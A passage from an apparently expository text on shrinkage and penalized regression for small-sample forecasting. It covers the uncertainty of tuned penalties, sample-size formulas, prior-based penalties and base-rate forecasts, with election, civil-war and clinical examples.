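A forecaster can easily recognize this situation because the penalized and unpenalized coefficients are almost the same and the error on the sample is close to the held-out error. Shrinkage does no harm here, but any benefit is likely too small to measure. By the earlier rule for held-out comparisons, detecting the 0.16% improvement (0.2% in the table) in the low-risk model with 262 patients would take about 10,000 new patients.

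Uniform shrinkage also does not help a forecaster who only wants to rank cases, such as countries by their risk of war, because multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number does not change the order of the forecasts.

### An uncertain penalty

In the blood pressure model for low-risk patients, the improvement from shrinkage grows as the sample gets smaller, but so does the uncertainty about S. With 50 patients, the resamples gave values of S from 0.43, which would remove more than half of every coefficient, to 1.21, which would enlarge them all. Riley and colleagues call such ranges confidence intervals, but strictly they describe how much the right factor varies from one resample to the next, which is the uncertainty that matters to someone with a single sample.

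The researchers then applied the two ends of each range to the model and compared the forecasts. With 262 patients, the forecasts differed by no more than 7 or 8 mmHg for most people and by more than 10 mmHg for only seven. With 50 patients, they differed by more than 10 mmHg for ten people and by more than 15 mmHg for three of those ten.

A shrinkage factor estimated from 20 elections is no more reliable. In the earlier example of five weak effects, each with a noncentrality of 1, the best factor is 0.5. Over repeated samples, χ² averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 5.5. When χ² is one standard deviation below its average, the formula gives a negative factor, which the forecaster sets to zero, and when it is one above, the formula gives 0.68. So ordinary samples can lead the forecaster to discard the predictors entirely or to keep two thirds of every coefficient.

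Cross-validation has the same problem. Riley and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 20 predictors, only five of which had real effects. Sample sizes ran from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, and half the cases had the event. For each size they created 500 datasets, fitted ridge, lasso, elastic net, two kinds of uniform shrinkage and ordinary regression to each, and scored every model on 5,000 new cases.

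For all three penalties, the chosen λ varied more in smaller samples, and the forecasts varied more when λ did. In the smallest samples, some methods produced calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. In large samples, the methods performed similarly, with slopes averaging close to 1 and ranging, for example, from 0.8 to 1.2.

Results on real data are similar. *Think before you shrink* (van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues, 2023) split a health survey of 21,570 people into hundreds of small samples and predicted blood pressure in each from 17 predictors, five of which were random numbers. With 50 people per sample, the ridge penalty λ could differ between samples by a factor of about 7 to 20 (two to three natural log units), although the best λ for the population was the same because all the samples came from one survey.

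To check for this problem, the forecaster can repeat the whole tuning on a few hundred resamples and examine the spread of the chosen λ or of the shrinkage factor. In Riley and colleagues' examples, the spread grew quickly once the average shrinkage factor fell below 0.9. The forecaster can also rerun the cross-validation with a new random assignment of cases to folds. If λ changes a lot, the data contain little information about it. A stable λ is only mildly reassuring, because the folds still come from the same cases.

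### Too little shrinkage when it is most needed

Van Calster and colleagues found that samples needing more shrinkage usually get less of it, which makes uncertainty in the estimated shrinkage factor more of a worry.

Their study covers 60 scenarios for medical risk models, combining five values of events per variable (3, 5, 10, 20 and 50), three sets of predictors (five real, ten real, or five real and five useless), two levels of correlation and two event rates. For each scenario they drew 1,000 samples, fitted eight methods to each sample, and scored the models on a separate population of a million simulated patients.

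The score is based on the logarithm of the calibration slope, so slopes of 0.5 and 2 count as equally far from the ideal of 1. The spread in the table is the root mean squared distance from that ideal. A spread of 0.69 means the slope is typically off by a factor of two. The scenarios in the table have five real, uncorrelated predictors, and half the patients have the event.

| Method | Median slope, 50 cases | Spread, 50 cases | Median slope, 100 cases | Spread, 100 cases |
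|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Uniform shrinkage, by formula | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Uniform shrinkage, by bootstrap | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Ridge | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Lasso | 1.06 | 2.91 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Firth's correction | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

With 50 cases, ridge and lasso have median slopes much closer to 1 than ordinary regression does, but their slopes have a larger spread. With 100 cases, every other method in the table has a slightly smaller spread than ordinary regression.

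Lasso's spread of 2.91 is inflated, because the researchers arbitrarily gave a slope of 10 to any lasso model that kept no predictors. Even that does not fully explain the figure, since a slope of 10 is only 2.3 log units from the ideal. The study's supplementary tables list a spread of 1.07 for lasso in this scenario, and lasso kept no predictors in 17% of the samples. That spread seems more believable, and it is still worse than with no shrinkage.

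The researchers also compared the shrinkage that each method applied with the shrinkage that would have given a slope of 1 in that sample. With 50 cases, the correlation between the two was −0.54 for ridge, −0.36 for lasso and about −0.6 for both kinds of uniform shrinkage. Samples that needed more shrinkage therefore tended to get less. Van Houwelingen had already noticed this in a small simulation of uniform shrinkage in *Shrinkage and Penalized Likelihood as Methods to Improve Predictive Accuracy* (2001).

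The reason is easiest to see with one predictor in a linear model. Suppose the predictor's t-statistic has a noncentrality of 2. Multiplying the estimate by 2/t, where t is the t-statistic in the sample, would correct it. The forecaster doesn't know the noncentrality and has to use the shrinkage formula, which for one predictor is 1 − 1/t². Leave-one-out cross-validation of a ridge penalty gives roughly the same factor.

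| t-statistic in the sample | Factor that would correct it | Factor from the formula | Estimate after shrinking (truth is 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.43 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2.67 |

When chance inflates the estimate to 3, the predictor looks strong, so the formula shrinks the estimate by only 11%, although reaching the true value of 2 would take 33%. When chance lowers the estimate to 1.4, the predictor looks weak, so the formula halves an estimate that is already too small. Cross-validation doesn't help, because if the noise in 20 elections happens to line up with economic growth, growth will also seem to forecast each left-out election well, and cross-validation will choose a weak penalty.

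The negative correlation appears when the true effects are fixed and only the noise differs between samples, as in each of these simulated scenarios. A large t-statistic is still evidence of a large effect, and across many forecasting problems, those with a larger χ² do need less shrinkage. A forecaster with one sample can't tell whether its χ² is high because of the effects or because of the noise, so the negative correlation is not a reason to do the opposite of what the tuning suggests.

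Firth's correction was the exception, with a correlation of +0.62 at 50 cases. This is probably because it shrinks extreme forecasts the most, and overfitting is likely to be worst there. But it shrinks forecasts only a little overall, and its median slope of 0.67 is still far below 1.

Van Calster and colleagues also give a real example, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its developers tried 52 parameters on 754 patients, 191 of whom had a malignant tumor, and kept 12 predictors without any shrinkage. Despite the risk of overfitting, the calibration slope on 312 held-out patients was 1.09, so the forecasts were slightly less extreme than they should have been. Uniform shrinkage would have multiplied the coefficients by 0.89 and moved the slope to 1.22, further from the ideal value of 1. Only 75 of the held-out patients had a malignant tumor, however, so the true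 slope could well be below 1.

Forecasters cannot detect this failure in their own sample, because that requires knowing the true effects, but they can estimate how common it would be. Van de Wiel and colleagues suggest fitting a model to the data, treating its coefficients as the truth, and simulating new outcomes many times for the same predictor values. For the election model, this means generating perhaps 1,000 sets of 20 vote shares, running least squares and ridge on each, and counting how often ridge gets closer to the assumed coefficients. The result depends on which coefficients are assumed. Least-squares coefficients are too large on average, which makes shrinkage look less useful than it is, so a shrunken fit is a better starting point.

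### Penalties that depend on one case

When events are rare, tuning can push the penalty in logistic regression to an extreme. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two datasets that differ by a single event. Each has 100 cases and one yes/no predictor, with a true coefficient of 1. The researchers tuned the ridge penalty by leave-one-out deviance over a grid from 0.000001 to 100 (on a scale that doesn't divide by the number of cases).

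| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events when the predictor is "no" | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Events when the predictor is "yes" | 9 of 80 | 9 of 80 |
| Ordinary estimate | infinite | 0.88 |
| λ chosen by cross-validation | 0.000001 | 100 |
| Ridge estimate at that λ | no usable value | 0.06 |
| Firth's correction | 1.70 | 0.55 |

In dataset 1, none of the 20 "no" cases had the event. When cross-validation leaves one of them out, the other 19 give a forecast of zero, which is correct. Any shrinkage would raise that forecast above zero and make the deviance worse. Shrinkage barely affects the 80 "yes" cases, so tuning results in the weakest penalty on the grid, even though the ordinary estimate is infinite and a penalty is badly needed.

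In dataset 2, one of the "no" cases had the event. When cross-validation leaves that case out, the forecast based on the other 19 is again zero, which is wrong for the case left out. The deviance for that case is very large unless the penalty is strong enough to pull the forecast up towards the overall event rate. It outweighs the deviance from the other 99 cases, so the tuning chooses the strongest penalty on the grid. The ordinary estimate of 0.88 was close to the truth, but ridge shrank it almost to zero.

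Šinkovec and colleagues then simulated 72 scenarios with 100 to 500 cases and event rates of 10% or 25%. Their benchmark was an ideal ridge model, with the best λ for each dataset chosen using the true probabilities. The tuned λ was mostly negatively correlated with the ideal one, whichever of the usual tuning criteria they used. In scenarios with moderate effects, the tuned λ often varied widely and was too strong. Even with 500 cases, tuned ridge still produced many very poor calibration slopes when events were rare and effects were moderate.

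The warning sign here is that the chosen λ sits at one end of the grid. With few events, the forecaster should tabulate the events against each yes/no predictor and look for cells with zero events or one before following the usual advice to extend the grid. The forecaster can also remove each event in turn and tune again. If λ moves from one end of the grid to the other, the penalty depends on a single case.

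### One penalty for strong and weak predictors

Ridge with a single λ does badly when one predictor matters much more than the rest, as the earlier five-predictor example showed. Van de Wiel and colleagues tested this in a simulation based loosely on the low-risk blood pressure model, in which the treatment has a much larger effect than any other predictor. They gave the treatment a coefficient of −0.25 and the other six predictors coefficients of 0.05 or −0.05, set the noise variance to 1, and drew 1,000 samples of 50 patients.

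If the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the treatment's noncentrality is about 1.8 and each other predictor's is about 0.35. The best single shrinkage factor for all the coefficients is then 0.36, while the best individual factors would be 0.76 for the treatment and 0.11 for each weak predictor. Ridge therefore shrinks the treatment effect to about −0.09, whereas the treatment's own best factor would leave it at −0.19.

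Across the simulated samples, ordinary ridge had a mean squared error of 0.096 against the true expected outcome. A version with one λ for the treatment and another for the other predictors had an error of 0.079, about 18% lower. When the researchers made all seven effects the same size, the two versions did about equally well. In the real survey data, ridge also shrank the coefficient of body mass index, one of the strongest predictors of blood pressure, far too much.

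A large drop in the coefficient of a predictor with a large t-statistic is a sign of too much shrinkage. By the one-predictor formula, a predictor with a t-statistic of 4 should lose only about 6% of its coefficient. If ridge removes a quarter, the weak predictors are determining the penalty. Held-out errors can also reveal the problem. If the growth coefficient in the election model is shrunk too far, the model will tend to underestimate the incumbent party in booms and overestimate it in recessions, so a plot of the errors (actual minus predicted) against growth will slope upward. With 20 elections, that slope would have to be steep to stand out from the noise.

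### A future unlike the sample

The studies in this section all assume that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Riley and colleagues define the right shrinkage factor under that assumption, and Van Calster and colleagues tested their models on a population identical to the one they sampled. Forecasters of elections or inflation can't be sure of this, and neither can many doctors. Van de Wiel and colleagues say that a medical model often needs recalibrating anyway when used on a somewhat different population.

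Ridge can forecast worse than least squares when future predictor values differ from past ones, because it increases the error in the strong coefficients while reducing the error in the weak ones. Take the earlier pattern with one strong effect (a noncentrality of 4) and four useless predictors, and suppose the strong predictor is growth. In an ordinary year, ridge at its best λ has an expected error of 1.24σ², compared with 1.30σ² for least squares. In a year when growth is four standard deviations from its mean, ridge's expected error is 2.36σ², which is 15% worse than the 2.05σ² for least squares. If one of the useless predictors is that far from its mean instead, ridge is 18% better.

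Effects can also change between the sample and the next election. Suppose a predictor had a noncentrality of 3 in the sample, so the best shrinkage factor was 0.9. The table gives the expected squared error of its coefficient, in units of the least-squares variance, when the true effect at the next election is weaker, unchanged or stronger.

| True effect at the next election | No shrinkage | Shrinkage by the factor 0.9 |
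|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 3.25 | 4.05 |

Shrinkage improves forecasts when effects weaken and worsens them when effects strengthen. Effects in American presidential elections have probably weakened since 1984, as Campbell warned. But the best shrinkage factor for a weakened effect of 1.5 would be 0.45, which cross-validation on the old data could not have found.

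A forecaster can spot unusual predictor values in advance by comparing the new case with the sample's mean and standard deviation. If a value is more than about two standard deviations from the mean, it is worth comparing the shrunken and unshrunken forecasts. A change in the predictors' effects is much harder to spot. Several recent held-out errors in the same direction may be a sign of one, but forecast errors for three elections in a row will fall in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time.

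### What the calibration slope leaves out

Several of these results judge a model by its calibration slope, which isn't the same as its forecast error. A model can have a poor slope and still forecast better than the alternative. Suppose new outcomes have a slope of a on a model's forecasts, and let V be the extra squared error from ignoring the model and forecasting the average every time, compared with a perfectly recalibrated version of the model. The extra squared error from leaving the model as it is comes to

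(1/a − 1)² × V

| Calibration slope | Distance from 1 in logs | Extra error, in multiples of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 182 | 5.2 | 0.99 |

Forecasts that are too timid never do worse than predicting the average, but the error from forecasts that are too extreme has no upper limit. A score based on the logarithm of the slope does not reflect this difference. It gives the same penalty to a slope of 2 (too timid) as to a slope of 0.5 (too extreme), and it gives a very large penalty to a nearly constant forecast.

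The slopes of 0.29 and 182 in the table come from Van Calster and colleagues' scenario with 50 cases. According to the study's supplementary tables, 5% of the samples had a slope below 0.29 with ordinary regression, and 5% had a slope above 182 with ridge. The ridge models with slopes above 182 forecast almost the same risk for every patient. They account for at least 70% of the mean square used to calculate ridge's spread of 1.39, yet each forecasts about as well as the average risk would. The ordinary regressions with a slope of 0.29 forecast far worse than the average risk would.

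That scenario was also one of the least favorable to shrinkage. According to the supplementary tables, ridge had a smaller spread than ordinary regression in 39 of the 60 scenarios, the same spread to two decimals in 11, and a larger one in 10. Nine of those 10 had five real predictors and no useless ones. With 50 cases and a correlation of 0.5 between the predictors, which is closer to the election model, the spread was 0.58 for ordinary regression, 0.45 for ridge and 0.39 for lasso.

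Other studies support shrinkage when the measure is forecast error. In van de Wiel and colleagues' survey data, ridge with about 85 people forecast as accurately as least squares with about 135. In Šinkovec and colleagues' simulations, tuning by cross-validation generally gave the most accurate probabilities when the model included useless predictors, even though the chosen penalty λ was unstable. Fixing the penalty in advance gave more accurate probabilities when the effects were strong and every predictor had a real effect.

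Researchers also don't always measure calibration the same way. The usual measure is the slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts, but van de Wiel and colleagues regress the forecasts on the true values. By their measure, least squares has an average slope of 1 and ridge's slope is too low. By the usual measure, the least-squares slope is too low and shrinkage corrects it. If the right shrinkage factor is 0.8, the unshrunk model has a slope of about 1 on their measure and 0.8 on the usual one, while the shrunken model has slopes of about 0.8 and 1. No factor can make both slopes equal to 1 unless the coefficients have no error.

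Calibration matters most when someone acts on the predicted value itself, for example a doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 10%. In that case an unstable calibration slope is a problem even if the average error is lower.

Penalties reduce forecast error more in smaller samples, although Riley and colleagues conclude that they work best in samples large enough to need only a little shrinkage, about 10% or less. In their blood pressure example, the largest expected reduction is 0.2% of the noise variance with 262 patients and 3% with 50. Their advice makes more sense as a warning against building a model from 50 patients when the researcher could wait and collect more.

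## What to do when the sample is too small for either remedy

Dropping predictors by significance test and setting the shrinkage penalty by cross-validation both use the sample's outcomes to decide how complex the model should be. A very small sample has too few outcomes to determine this, so the forecaster has to estimate fewer quantities from the data or use knowledge from outside it.

### Check the sample size

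Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020), recommend four calculations for a new medical risk model and advise using the largest answer. The calculation that most often decides the matter limits overfitting:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of cases needed and p is the number of candidate coefficients, including any the forecaster might later drop. S is the target shrinkage factor, usually 0.9. R² is the fit the forecaster expects on new cases, using the ordinary R² for a linear model and the Cox-Snell version for a yes/no outcome. The Cox-Snell R² is 1 − exp(−χ²/n), where χ² is the drop in deviance from adding the predictors.

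The formula is the uniform shrinkage formula solved for n. Dividing R² by S converts the fit expected on new cases into the larger fit expected in the sample. With five predictors, an R² of 0.2 and S = 0.9, the formula gives 199 cases. In a sample of that size χ² is about 50, so the shrinkage factor is (50 − 5)/50 = 0.9. An R² of 0.1 raises the requirement to 425 cases, and an R² of 0.3 lowers it to 124.

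The expected R² should come from an earlier model of the same outcome, preferably one tested on new cases. The unadjusted R² from the forecaster's own sample is unsuitable because overfitting inflates it and makes the sample look adequate. With 20 elections, five useless predictors would produce an R² of about 0.26 by chance.

If no earlier model exists, a common default for yes/no outcomes is 15% of the highest R² possible at the outcome's event rate. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a study of depression relapse, used this default because no earlier model had reported a Cox-Snell R². With an assumed relapse rate of 20%, the default R² was 0.0945. The table applies the default to five predictors.

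| Share of cases with the event | Highest possible R² | Assumed R² | Cases needed | Events per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.113 | 375 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.095 | 449 | 18.0 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.049 | 891 | 8.9 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.027 | 1,660 | 6.6 |

The last column shows why no single number of events per variable works. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) adds that such rules don't account for how strong the predictors are or how they correlate. The 15% default was cautious in the simulations in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*. When all ten predictors had real effects, the models' R² on new cases was higher than the assumed value in all 500 runs.

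A forecaster with a fixed sample can use the formula in reverse to find how many predictors it supports. The 1,000 country-years with 20 wars support three. For the elections, suppose the vote has a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise is 3 points, so that R² is 0.64. Twenty elections then support two or three predictors, about as many as the published models use. (The version for linear models gives slightly larger samples, so this is a little generous.)

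Another of the four calculations checks whether the sample is large enough to estimate the average outcome. For a yes/no outcome, estimating the overall rate to within 5 percentage points takes 385 cases if the rate is 50% and 139 if it is 10%. Rare events need a tighter margin. If wars begin in 2% of country-years, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 country-years. For a linear model, estimating the size of the noise to within 10% takes 234 + p cases. With 20 elections and six coefficients, a noise estimate of 3 points is compatible with anything from 2.2 to 4.7, so the forecaster should treat the width of any forecast interval as uncertain.

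Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) report in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* that the overfitting formula gives too few cases when the predictors separate events from non-events well. The shortfall is about 20% at a C-statistic of 0.8, and at 0.9 the sample needs to be twice as large. The formula also targets the average calibration slope, and the slope from a single sample can be far from that average. In their simulations with four predictors, a C-statistic of 0.7 and a 10% event rate, samples that gave a typical slope of 0.9 produced a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 only 54% of the time. Raising that to 80% took 2.7 times as many cases.

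A model fitted to a sample below the recommended size can still be useful, but ordinary regression will need more than 10% shrinkage, and the sample gives a poor estimate of how much more.

### Cut the list before looking at the outcomes

If more data aren't available, the forecaster can reduce the number of candidate coefficients, p. In an example from Riley and colleagues, cutting p from 30 to 20 lowers the sample needed for a model of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy) from 5,249 women to 3,500.

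Cutting predictors only helps in this way if the forecaster decides which ones to drop without using the outcomes. If the decision is based on subject knowledge, noise in the outcomes can't affect it, so selection doesn't exaggerate the remaining coefficients as it does with a significance test. The standard errors also stay valid, and a new sample would lead to the same list of predictors.

The earlier five-predictor example shows how much the total squared error depends on whether the knowledge is good or bad. The table uses the mixed pattern, with noncentralities of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Keeping a predictor adds 1 to the total squared error, and dropping it adds its ψ².

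| Rule | Total error |
|---|---|
| Keep all five | 5.00 |
| Delete if it fails a 5% test | 6.20 |
| Ridge, best possible λ | 3.68 |
| Drop the two useless predictors in advance | 3.00 |
| Drop the three weakest in advance | 3.00 |
| Drop two at random in advance | 8.60 |
| Drop the strongest and one useless one in advance | 12.00 |

Dropping predictors based on correct knowledge of which ones to remove produces better forecasts than even the best ridge penalty, but dropping them by guesswork produces worse forecasts than leaving the regression unchanged. A forecaster should therefore keep a predictor unless there are real grounds for dropping it.

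The forecaster can drop some predictors without knowing their effects, such as one whose value won't be available at forecast time, one that hardly varies, or one of two near-duplicates. Other cuts depend on earlier research. Riley and colleagues warn against taking a "quick look" at the full model's coefficients before choosing what to cut, because that lets the outcomes influence the choice. Plotting each predictor against the vote has the same problem.

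Election forecasters have particular trouble finding outside knowledge because they already know how every election since 1948 turned out, and much of the theory about why incumbents win came from those same elections. Evidence from other countries or voter surveys is closer to outside knowledge.

van de Wiel and colleagues object to discarding predictors in advance, because this amounts to an infinite penalty on each one. They would keep the doubtful predictors and penalize them more heavily. Šinkovec and colleagues, whose simulations showed that useless predictors hurt every method, recommend removing noise by subject knowledge, but being generous to predictors whose effect is merely uncertain. These positions are compatible. The forecaster can drop the predictors that have a clear case against them and give the uncertain ones a stronger penalty.

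### Set the penalty from outside knowledge

Since ridge is equivalent to a prior belief about the size of the coefficients, the forecaster can state that belief directly instead of tuning λ. For logistic regression, the belief is easiest to express as an odds ratio, the factor by which a predictor multiplies the odds of the event. Suppose the forecaster is 95% sure that a one-standard-deviation change in a predictor multiplies the odds by something between 1/4 and 4. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, which should be 1.96 standard deviations of the prior, so the standard deviation is 0.71 and the variance is 0.5. In the scaling used here,

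λ = 1/(n × prior variance)

which is 0.002 for 1,000 country-years. A more cautious range of 1/16 to 16 has a variance of 2 and gives a quarter of that penalty.

In a linear model, the ridge penalty λ is σ²/(nτ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the sample size and τ² is the prior variance of each standardized coefficient. If the forecaster is 95% sure that a one-standard-deviation change in any predictor moves the vote by less than 2 points, the prior variance is 1.04. With 20 elections and a noise standard deviation of 3 points, λ is 0.43, so uncorrelated predictors keep 70% of their least-squares coefficients.

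The belief doesn't have to be very accurate. For a predictor with a noncentrality of 1.5, the best λ is 0.44. The table shows the expected squared error of the predictor's coefficient when the forecaster's λ is too small or too large, scaled so that least squares has an error of 1.

| λ compared with the best value | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.83 |
| One half | 0.74 |
| Equal | 0.69 |
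| Double | 0.78 |
| Four times | 1.05 |

A λ that is half or twice the best value keeps most of the gain from shrinkage. Penalties tuned on samples of 50 can differ from one another by far more than a factor of two, as the last section showed. Too strong a penalty does more harm than too weak a one, which supports the advice of Šinkovec and colleagues to prefer a weaker penalty when in doubt.

Šinkovec and colleagues tried the 1/4-to-4 prior on their two datasets that differed by a single event, for which tuning had chosen penalties at opposite ends of the grid. The prior gave coefficients of 1.54 and 0.65, against a true value of 1. In their wider simulations of medical data, it estimated the strongest predictor's coefficient more accurately than tuned ridge or Firth's correction did. Its calibration slopes were close to 1 when effects were strong, but below 1 when effects were moderate,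 because the prior allowed for larger effects than existed and so shrank the coefficients too little.

The penalty can differ between predictors. Van de Wiel and colleagues tested this on their blood pressure survey. They put age, sex and body mass index in one group, because earlier studies had linked them to blood pressure, and the other 14 predictors in a second group. Each group had its own λ. The software chose both values by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over the prior distribution of the coefficients, so it didn't need cross-validation.

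With 50 people per sample, two-penalty ridge was as accurate as ordinary ridge with about 85. When the researchers assigned predictors to the two groups at random, it did nearly as well as ordinary ridge. Leaving the first group unpenalized worked as well as penalizing both when the groups were sensible, but worse when they were random, because the method couldn't correct a bad grouping.

Estimating two penalties from 50 people adds uncertainty, and the forecast intervals were too narrow, covering the true value 90% of the time instead of 95%. A Bayesian version treated each group's prior width as unknown and gave it a half-Cauchy prior, which favors moderate widths but allows large ones. Its intervals covered the true value 97% of the time. In the simulation with one strong treatment effect, its forecast error was 29% lower than ordinary ridge's, compared with 18% lower for two penalties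 without the extra prior.

Twenty elections are too few to estimate two penalties for five predictors, so the forecaster should set them in advance. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 2 points for growth and approval and 0.7 for the other three. If the predictors are uncorrelated, growth and approval would keep 90% of their coefficients and the other three would keep 52%. Ordinary ridge software can do this if the forecaster multiplies each standardized predictor by its prior standard deviation, turns off the software's own standardization, and sets λ to σ²/n, here 0.45.

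The widths of these priors, like the choice of which predictors to cut, must come from information outside the 20 elections. Van de Wiel and colleagues suggest basing a prior on data from similar studies, while letting the new data change the width if the two disagree.

### Tune the penalty on samples of full size

A forecaster who has no useful outside knowledge can still tune λ more carefully. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on only 90% of the cases and therefore needs a little more shrinkage than the final model will. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, propose a way to avoid this. With 900 cases, it works as follows:

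1. Draw 1,000 cases at random, with replacement, from the 900.
2. Run ordinary ten-fold cross-validation on the 1,000, so that each model trains on 900 cases, and record the deviance at every λ.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times and average the deviance at each λ.
4. Pick the λ with the lowest average and refit the model at that λ on the original 900 cases.

Bootstrap tuning is a similar method. The forecaster draws 900 cases with replacement from the original 900, fits the model at every λ, scores each fit on the original cases, and averages the scores over many draws. The two methods gave almost identical results.

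The main simulation used 12 predictors, seven of them useless, to forecast an event that half the patients had. The recommended sample size was 900. The table shows how often each method's calibration slope fell between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Cases | Ordinary regression | Ridge or lasso, modified tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 680 | 35% | about 53% |
| 900 | 46% | about 65% |

Modified tuning did as well with about 600 cases as ordinary regression did with 900, on a measure that combines the average slope with its spread. Standard tuning gave slopes that varied more and were more often too high. But a uniform shrinkage factor, estimated by bootstrap, did about as well as the modified penalties.

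Training on smaller samples probably isn't the main reason standard tuning shrinks too much. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on all but one case, yet it still chose a larger λ and gave worse calibration than the new methods. Another difference is that training and scoring cases overlap in resampled data, which favors weak penalties.

The effect is easy to calculate for bootstrap tuning in a linear model with p uncorrelated predictors. A fit to a resample scatters around the original estimates, and the score measures its distance from those estimates and not from the true effects. The best-scoring λ is then p/χ², and the shrinkage factor is

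χ²/(χ² + p)

The usual formula gives (χ² − p)/χ², which is roughly what standard cross-validation gives too. For five predictors:

| χ² | Usual formula | Bootstrap tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 15.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The first three rows are the typical range for five weak effects, where the best factor is 0.5. Bootstrap tuning shrinks too little on average, but it varies much less from sample to sample than the usual formula. Its total error is therefore lower, at 3.16 versus 3.40 for five weak effects, 4.20 versus 4.61 for the mixed pattern, and 4.31 versus 4.67 for one strong effect. The main danger is a set of useless predictors. Their χ² averages 5, and at that value bootstrap tuning keeps half of every coefficient.

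The last row corresponds to the recommended sample size, where the two rules nearly agree. Pavlou and colleagues tested sizes from half the recommended number to a quarter above it, so their results provide little evidence about samples of 20 elections. They also measured success mainly by the calibration slope. In a test on data from 16,679 heart valve patients, with training samples around the recommended size of 2,200, modified tuning improved the slopes, but standard ridge had a marginally better Brier score. When the data show separation, they advise against their method and recommend Firth's correction.

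Averaging over resamples helps in any case. Riley and colleagues found that ridge's penalty varied less when they took the median λ from 200 resamples than when they ran cross-validation once.

### Combine the predictors

The forecaster can combine the predictors into a few weighted sums and estimate one coefficient for each, rather than deleting any predictors. With growth and approval correlated at 0.9, the first principal component is their sum, which carries 95% of their joint variance, and the second is their difference. Keeping only the sum gives the two predictors equal weights, which works well for predictors this similar. Partial least squares is a related method that also uses the outcome to set the weights. It weights each predictor by how well it forecasts the outcome, adds them up, and then repeats this on whatever the first combination left unexplained.

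Lohmann, Groenwold and van Smeden (2023), in *Comparison of likelihood penalization and variance decomposition approaches for clinical prediction models*, compared methods that combine predictors against methods that penalize coefficients in 1,050 simulated medical scenarios. The scenarios had 4 to 64 predictors and 3 to 100 events per variable, and up to half of the predictors were useless. For each scenario, the researchers drew 20 pairs of datasets, using one dataset in each pair to build the models and the other to test them.

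Nearly all methods beat ordinary logistic regression on average. Ridge, lasso and elastic net consistently ranked above the combinations on the C-statistic and the Brier score, with elastic net best overall. The gaps on these measures were small, but the calibration slopes differed more. Combinations tended to give slopes below 1, so their forecasts were still too extreme, while the penalties gave slopes slightly above 1. Above about 25 events per variable, most differences in calibration disappeared.

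One version of the principal components method chose its components by AIC. This amounts to a 16% significance test on each component, so it has the same faults as deletion. Components chosen by cross-validation did worse than ordinary regression on several measures. The simulated predictors had an average correlation of only about 0.25, which makes them hard to summarize in a few components. Combinations of predictors might do better with economic indicators that rise and fall together, though this study doesn't test that.

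The researchers also built models of arterial disease from 600 people, 50 of whom had it. The calibration slope was 0.13 for ordinary regression and 0.97, close to the ideal of 1, for cross-validated components. But the components model was the worst or nearly the worst on every other measure.

Combining predictors is safest when the forecaster sets the combination without using the outcome data, as with the single economic index in The Economist's election model. If the predictors measure different things, though, a penalty is the better choice on this evidence.

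### Forecast the base rate

The remaining option is to forecast the average past outcome, without any predictors. For a yes/no outcome, this average is the base rate, such as 2% for civil war onset.

We can calculate when this beats least squares. By the first section's formula for fresh, normally distributed predictors, a model with p predictors has a lower expected error than the average only if its true R² is above

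p/(n − 2)

With 20 elections, five predictors must explain more than 28% of the variance in the vote, and two predictors more than 11%. Overfitting inflates R² in the sample. With five predictors, a true R² of 28% gives an R² of about 47% in the sample, so a fit that looks respectable may only break even. Adjusted R², which corrects for the number of coefficients, is the better figure to compare with the threshold.

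For logistic regression, a rough equivalent is that the predictors should lower the deviance by more than 2p, which is the AIC's rule applied to the whole model. In the civil war example, five predictors lowered it by 20, twice the minimum. If the forecaster had started with 15 candidates, the minimum would be 30, and the unshrunken model would probably forecast worse than a flat forecast of 2%.

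These thresholds apply to models without shrinkage. Shrinkage lets the forecaster move part of the way toward the average past vote. When the evidence is close, averaging the model's forecast with the average past vote is a reasonable compromise. In a linear model, this is the same as halving every slope.

The held-out comparison gives a second check, since it already includes the intercept-only model, which forecasts the base rate. If that model has the lower held-out error, the forecaster should use it unless there is strong outside evidence that the predictors matter. A slightly lower error for the model with predictors is only weak evidence in its favor. If the errors are tied, economic growth has enough support from outside any one sample to stay in the model, but a predictor found by searching a database does not.

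It also helps to check how much the forecasts vary. If a penalized model of civil war gives every country a risk between 1.7% and 2.4%, and nobody would act differently across that range, the base rate is just as useful and needs no data on the predictors.

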